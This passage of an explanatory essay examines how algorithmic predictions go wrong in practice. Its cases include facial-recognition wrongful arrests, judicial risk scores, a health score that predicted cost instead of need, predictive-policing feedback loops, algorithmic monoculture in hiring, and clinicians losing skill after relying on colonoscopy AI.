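A lineup like this adds little evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, while the police had chosen the other five people because they resembled Dillon. He was therefore likely to look most like the man the manager remembered, even though he was innocent. Counting the match and the lineup as separate proof is the same mistake the radiologists made when they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and an independent identification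 would multiply those odds by 18. An officer who treats the lineup as independent arrives at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the witness has only noticed the same resemblance as the software, the chance is still 10%.

The investigator also had evidence against the match. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. The complaint alleges that the warrant application left this out, along with Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, according to Good Morning America.

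Face searches normally return false candidates, so the software's error alone need not have hurt Dillon. The police department's written policy treated results as "strictly investigative leads", although it did not specify what other evidence officers needed. Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* reports that Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, had also said publicly that a match was not enough for an arrest. If the complaint is accurate, most of the harm came from officers who treated the match as an identification and withheld evidence against it. Opacity contributed, because the investigator apparently never learned how many other candidates the search had returned or their scores, and the judge saw only the 93%.

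Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, allegedly treated a false facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She sued in 2026, and the complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs.

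ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a November ruling in Kentucky. Police had arrested a man for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he wasn't at the bank. He sued. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused to give the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case continues.

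Detroit changed its facial recognition rules as part of a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in 2020. The city paid $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Officers may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They also need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a lineup, as ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* explains. This keeps police from double-counting a match and the lineup that follows from it. A federal court can enforce the agreement until 2028. The police department said it had introduced three independent sign-offs after arresting Williams. If they were in force by February 2023, they did not prevent the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff that month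 after another false match and lineup.

Fifteen arrests are weak evidence of how often face searches go wrong, because some wrongful arrests never become public and the count doesn't include the number of searches. It also leaves out crimes that a search helped to solve. Human recognition isn't a safe alternative either. The complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated tasks, and the manager in Jacksonville Beach was certain when identifying the wrong man.

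### Judges who departed from risk scores

American judges who receive risk scores have often disregarded them. A pretrial score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and a sentencing score estimates the risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the scores' effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

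From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and recommended release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

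In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same moderate risk level. Judges' decisions could therefore lead to different bail terms for two people with the same score. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for regional trends. The two results are compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision, and many defendants' situations change after it.

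Virginia gave judges a sentencing score partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found in an early version of their study that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

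Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing crime. For example, young people reoffend more often, so they get higher risk scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than recommended may accept the forecast and still think the recommendation unjust. Under the measures used in experiments on reliance, this would look like rejecting correct advice.

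Opacity probably explains little of what happened in Virginia, because the score was simple and used facts such as the offence, age and previous convictions. *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Harvard's summary of a lecture by Stevenson, reports racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it, so replacing the score would have removed only some of the inequality. Judges remained free to ignore the score, which limited both the harm a bad score could do and the good an accurate one could do.

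*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) provides the strongest evidence that judges' own decisions can be worse than a model's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that releasing defendants by predicted risk could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. They assumed that judges would follow the model, but experience in Kentucky and Virginia gives reason to doubt that. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also have been deliberate leniency or severity.

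Sentencing scores have nevertheless spread. As of August 2023, Alabama, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon were among the states that used them in some form, and Colorado used them for sex offenders (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, *Online Appendix*).

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Such scores covered about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates from around 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital, with data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

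The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much their care would cost. The two often go together, because sick people tend to need expensive treatment. However, at the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients. The averages show how misleading cost could be:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
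|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but cost only 12% more. They also had fewer routine appointments and almost twice as many emergency visits, which suggests that many were not getting enough ordinary care. A model that predicts cost will rate someone who can't get an appointment as healthier than someone equally ill who can.

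The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital gave their doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above that line with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients would then have made up 46.5% of those above the line instead of 17.7%.

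Most of the harm came from predicting cost instead of need. The score could forecast cost accurately and still rank patients badly by need, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. An explanation of one patient's score probably wouldn't have either. It might have listed last year's low spending, which would look like a sensible reason for a low score to anyone who didn't know why the spending was low.

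The two cut-offs turned the ranking into unequal access to care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, so doctors' deference to the score can't explain who passed that cut-off. Below the 55th percentile, the score didn't prompt doctors to consider a patient. Unlike the Dutch parents and Robert Dillon, who at least knew that something had gone wrong, these patients had little chance to complain, because most people don't know when a hospital has passed them over for a programme they never applied to.

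Developers usually keep such models secret, which had prevented outside researchers from tracing biases to their cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84% without anyone having to abandon scoring or retrain thousands of doctors.

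## How a classifier's errors spread and reinforce themselves

Some errors are harder to correct than the one in the health score, because they enter the records used to train the next classifier or affect decisions at every institution that buys the same product. People who work with a classifier for years may also start making the same mistakes or lose the skill to spot them.

### Loans the bank never made

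A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the data it uses to retrain its classifier contains outcomes only for the people it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Because of this gap, the errors that survive over time are mostly wrongful refusals. Suppose a classifier puts the risk of default among recent immigrants at 40% when it is really 10%. The bank refuses them all, so it collects no evidence against the estimate, and retraining doesn't correct it. If the classifier instead put a true risk of 40% at 10%, the bank would grant the loans, see the defaults and correct the estimate.

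Officers supply some of the missing evidence only when they overrule a refusal. But they do this for applicants who look promising, so the results would make the refused group as a whole seem safer than it is. The bank would get a fairer estimate by approving a small random sample of the people it normally refuses. It would lose money on some of these loans but learn roughly how many good borrowers it turns away. Every lender that refuses people has this gap in its records, and without the missing data it is hard to say how far the gap distorts a particular bank's classifier.

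### Patrols sent to where police last found crime

Police records have a similar gap, since officers find crime mostly where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record. With 60 recorded crimes in district A and 40 in B, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. Any crime the officer finds goes on the record and makes a return visit more likely.

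Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, so the officer should visit them equally often. In the model, the long-run split of visits is instead random and depends on the starting counts. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the visits. If A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's long-run share averages 60% and will usually fall between 50% and 70%. More visits don't correct the imbalance, because each district adds new records in proportion to the visits it gets.

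If the crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would give B 52% of the patrols, but B eventually gets all of them. This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from equal starting counts, B's count would have to grow about 2,000-fold before B got even two-thirds of the patrols.

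The process speeds up when the districts differ more and when the model drops old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, where public health data suggested 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. They gradually removed old records to imitate the commercial software PredPol. A fair split would have given the first district 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there. Police records can also be badly skewed from the start. The first district had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen district had 7, although estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first.

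Calls from residents reduce the error because they don't depend on where the officer is. If calls and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first district about 60% of the patrols, close to the fair 57%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is a generous assumption.

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, and to discard more of them where officers patrol more. Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to either district, but make 900 visits to A and 100 to B:

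district A: 900 × 10% = 90 crimes found; keep 10% of them = 9

district B: 100 × 10% = 10 crimes found; keep 90% of them = 9

The remaining records correctly show equal crime. This correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without knowing how the software works. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on a simulation of PredPol, the forecasts fluctuated around the right split. Officers must still visit both districts sometimes for the correction to work.

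All of this evidence comes from models. The earlier work by Lum and Isaac that prompted it used PredPol's algorithm and real Oakland records, but it also simulated the patrols. Real officers may ignore the software, which would weaken the loop unless their own patrol habits follow the same records.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) counts the policing model as a special case of performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to forecast. Retraining then takes this form:

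next model = the model that best fits the data produced by using the current one

The process settles if retraining returns the same model, a condition called performative stability. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are riskier, which makes them more likely to default, so that a borrower's actual risk is 10% plus half the predicted risk. If the bank predicts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With more retraining, the prediction rises toward 20%, where it matches the default rate. An ordinary accuracy test would then show no problem, even though half the risk comes from the bank's response to its own forecast.

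If each extra point of predicted risk added more than a point of actual risk, the prediction would keep rising towards 100%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, retraining settles on a stable model that is also close to the best available. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), no single stable model may exist when predictions strongly affect outcomes. A review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a version in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the model and so change its effect on them.

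The theory doesn't show how often real lenders or police forces meet these conditions. A bank could check whether it does by charging a random sample of borrowers the standard rate regardless of their scores. If they defaulted less often than similar borrowers who were charged more, the bank would know that its own pricing was causing some of the defaults.

### Five employers and one classifier

Suppose five employers use different classifiers, each of which wrongly rejects good applicants 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five will reject a good applicant only 0.03% of the time (0.2 to the fifth power). If the employers share one classifier, the figure is 20%. Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture".

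Human reviewers can restore some independence between firms' decisions if they don't just follow the score. If the reviewer at each firm independently had a 50% chance of overturning the rejection, the applicant's chance of being rejected by all five firms would fall from 20% to 0.6%. If each reviewer had only a 10% chance, it would still be 12%.

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The table applies the model to three candidates, using a standard formula for ranking errors. Each firm ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time using its own judgment and 60% of the time using a shared algorithm.

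| Who uses the algorithm | Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 44.2% |
| One firm | 46.0% with the algorithm, 43.3% without |
| Both firms | 43.7% |

Each of two hiring firms does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither used it. If both use it and it ranks the best candidate last, neither hires that person. If they judge candidates separately, the second firm may notice a good candidate the first one missed.

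The loss is small, and in this example it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 62% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under certain conditions a harmful level of accuracy always exists, but they did not show that most algorithms are at that level. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

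According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to monoculture because they think it is wrong to shut the same people out everywhere, even if those people don't share a race or gender. In later work, Creel argues that these people could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them, and suggests that firms add some randomness to their decisions. Opacity makes the exclusion harder to fight. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whom employers repeatedly rejected before he learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

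Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people get no job, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the winner has already taken a job. In their view, the comparison between 0.03% and 20% is misleading because it assumes that firms hire everyone above a fixed score, which means that using different algorithms creates more jobs. This reply seems weaker for loans, since a bank that finds more good borrowers can often lend to more people. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that several algorithms together can contain more information than one, although a single algorithm that combined them could use that information too.

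### Shared rejections and shared mistakes

The hiring company pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Most of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days, so even different models scored an applicant on much the same evidence.

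Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than independent rejections would produce, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. That experiment covered different jobs and employers, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive.

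Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates whom independent interviewers would also have turned down, so the records don't show whether the shared rejections were errors. The system also didn't shut anyone out completely, since each applicant got at least 52 recommendations when the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

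Differences between groups were also larger in some positions than in the company's overall figures. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the American benchmark of 0.8. But about 11% of the individual positions with enough data failed the benchmark for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

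Language models share errors, at least on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

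Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But when each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got closer to their first choice if all firms used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highest had several offers to choose from. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's point that counting rejections is not enough.

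A second system from another vendor may therefore be less independent than a bank or employer expects. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI built for grading. An employer could test two systems on cases with known answers to see whether they get the same ones wrong. It could also have someone who hasn't seen the scores review a random sample of rejected applicants.

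### People who pick up the machine's bias

A person who follows a biased label makes one biased decision, but a person who absorbs the bias may repeat it when the AI isn't there. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one task, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If a classifier can't tell the two kinds of group apart, it matches the most training answers by always choosing the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers with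 the same slight bias toward "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they answered, saw another answer and could then change their own. The table shows only their first answers, which they gave before seeing the other answer for that group.

| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
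|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No clear change (average 51.5%) | No clear change (average 51.5%) |

People picked up the most bias when they knew the answers came from the AI. Both the AI's stronger bias and the label "AI" contributed.

Accurate advice improved people's own judgment in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After practice with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms had about equal influence, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

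Glickman and Sharot also used images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. There was no such increase in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

Stable Diffusion is a real product, but people saw its pictures only in an online experiment, and the researchers did not test how long any of these effects lasted. The face experiment covered only one turn of the loop, from people to AI and back to people. For the bias to keep growing, someone would have to train a new classifier on people's newly biased answers. A bank that trains its classifier on repayment records instead of loan officers' past decisions avoids copying the officers' bias directly, although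 it still has no repayment records for the people they refused. Practice on old cases with known results could also show officers whether their judgment had drifted.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

People who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it. If a doctor's skill declines, the doctor will notice fewer of the AI's mistakes and have more reason to depend on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors who performed them found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,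 in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other trend may have affected the results. The decline remained after adjustment, but the adjustment could account only for differences the researchers had recorded.

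A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
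|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with AI, but neither group's results changed significantly from before to after. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two did not change.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

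Other studies offer some evidence against a loss of skill, but they are no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, though gains from experience may have masked a decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that early training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they followed only six doctors.

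Working hospitals therefore provide some evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI, but the cause and duration of the loss remain uncertain. Researchers could randomly choose which doctors start using AI first, then compare both groups on unaided colonoscopies over the same months. Meanwhile, a hospital could keep a random share of procedures free of AI, which would give doctors practice and show whether they were finding less on their own.
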